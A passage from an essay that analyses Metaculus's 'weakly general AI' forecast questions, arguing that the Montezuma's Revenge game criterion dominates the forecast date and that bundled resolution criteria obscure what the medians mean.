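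Some people think AI has also met the spirit of the game criterion. The blog post *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes a test of Operator, an early OpenAI agent that used a computer by looking at the screen. The blogger made a simplified platform game with large, clear shapes, because Operator saw poorly. Operator eventually finished it, but only after the blogger explained that it was climbing a ladder even though it couldn't see itself move. The blogger was impressed by how it revised its strategy after mistakes, and concluded that it satisfied the criterion's original intention. That conclusion is too generous, because seeing the screen and controlling the character are part of the criterion, and the blogger conceded that Operator could do neither in the real game.

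Later models have done much more, including finishing a *Pokémon* game from screen images and learning the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Both let the player stop and think, whereas the hazards in *Montezuma's Revenge* keep moving. A modern model's training data also probably includes descriptions of all 24 rooms. The criteria limit SAT exams in the training data but don't mention walkthroughs, so a model might pass partly by recalling them.

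### The hardest criterion dominates

Metaculus still listed both questions as open on 26 October 2026. For the weak question, a little arithmetic shows how much a single criterion can matter. Suppose that by some date a system has a 95% chance of meeting each of the first three criteria and a 50% chance of meeting the fourth. If the four are independent, the chance of meeting them all is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.43.

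Making the first three criteria certain would raise the overall probability only to 50%, while raising the game criterion to 95% would bring it to 81%. A forecaster with these beliefs should therefore focus almost entirely on the *Montezuma's Revenge* criterion.

The criteria are unlikely to be independent, since a model that does well on one test tends to do well on others. This correlation raises the joint chance of meeting them all, but only up to 50%, the chance of meeting the game criterion alone. The joint chance is at least 35%, even if the failures overlap as little as possible.

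Someone must also run the test or vouch for the result. A developer's credible statement that its system could meet the criteria is enough, and the question's author and two AI experts vote if there is a dispute. But a company may see little reason to spend time on an old Atari game. If there were only a 70% chance that anyone would demonstrate or announce a success by the date in question, the 43% would drop to 30%, even with the same technology.

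These effects may help to explain why the two medians sometimes moved in opposite directions.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2025 | November 2027 | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

From November to July, the forecast date for the weak question stayed about two years away, moving later almost as fast as time passed. This happens when forecasters see the same chance of success every month and nobody succeeds. Over the same period, the date for the harder question moved eight months earlier. Forecasters apparently became more optimistic about AI in general, but not about the weak question's particular tests.

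Both dates then moved sharply earlier between July and October. Astra was released and succeeded at ARC-AGI-3 in that period, and a model that learns new games quickly is more likely to succeed at *Montezuma's Revenge*. But OpenAI also announced its automated research intern and a possible proof on the Navier–Stokes problem in the same few weeks, so we can't tell from the medians alone what changed people's minds.

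Earlier changes in the forecasts are just as hard to interpret. The median forecast for weak AGI was 2036 in February 2021, and The Decoder reported in 2023 that it had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. Google's language model PaLM and the game-playing Gato both appeared in the spring of 2022, and ChatGPT followed that November. In March 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), Mollick noted that forecasters expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT. Someone who followed only this date might have concluded that AI progress had been disappointing in the three years between.

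### Forecasting the fine print

The obvious complaint is that such questions forecast when somebody will satisfy a list of conditions, and readers mistake this for a forecast of AGI. The original title made this mistake more likely by using the words "Artificial General Intelligence". Metaculus's change to "weakly general" helped, but readers who see only the title and a date still won't learn that the date depends on a game from 1984.

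A related question shows why the conditions matter. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) set a limit of 30 minutes for learning the game, and its forecasters at one point gave a median of January 2026. That limit is much tighter than 100 hours, yet the date is almost two years earlier than the one forecast in November 2025 for weakly general AI. The 61 forecasters on the 30-minute question may have assumed that a specialised program would count, or they may have been a more optimistic group.

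People usually defend precise criteria by arguing that without them nobody can tell who was right. The Manifold question *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* was deliberately loose, to be decided by whether "industry experts" agreed that it had happened. One user wanted to bet but refused, saying that such experts are biased. Another bet against it, citing *Montezuma's Revenge* and the need for a unified system, which were criteria from the stricter question and did not appear in this one's terms.

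The defence is right that a forecast needs a checkable target, but that target doesn't have to combine four very different tests into one date. Metaculus could publish a separate forecast for each test, along with one for a single system that passes them all. Readers could then see whether a later date reflected slower progress in AI or only continued doubt about the game.

More skilful forecasters would still face this problem. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and welcomes them as an alternative to sites whose users argue over resolution criteria. But an AI forecaster asked when "weakly general AI" will arrive also needs to know what would count. Under Metaculus's four criteria, it would have to estimate when someone will get a general-purpose model through 24 rooms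 of an Atari game and announce the result.
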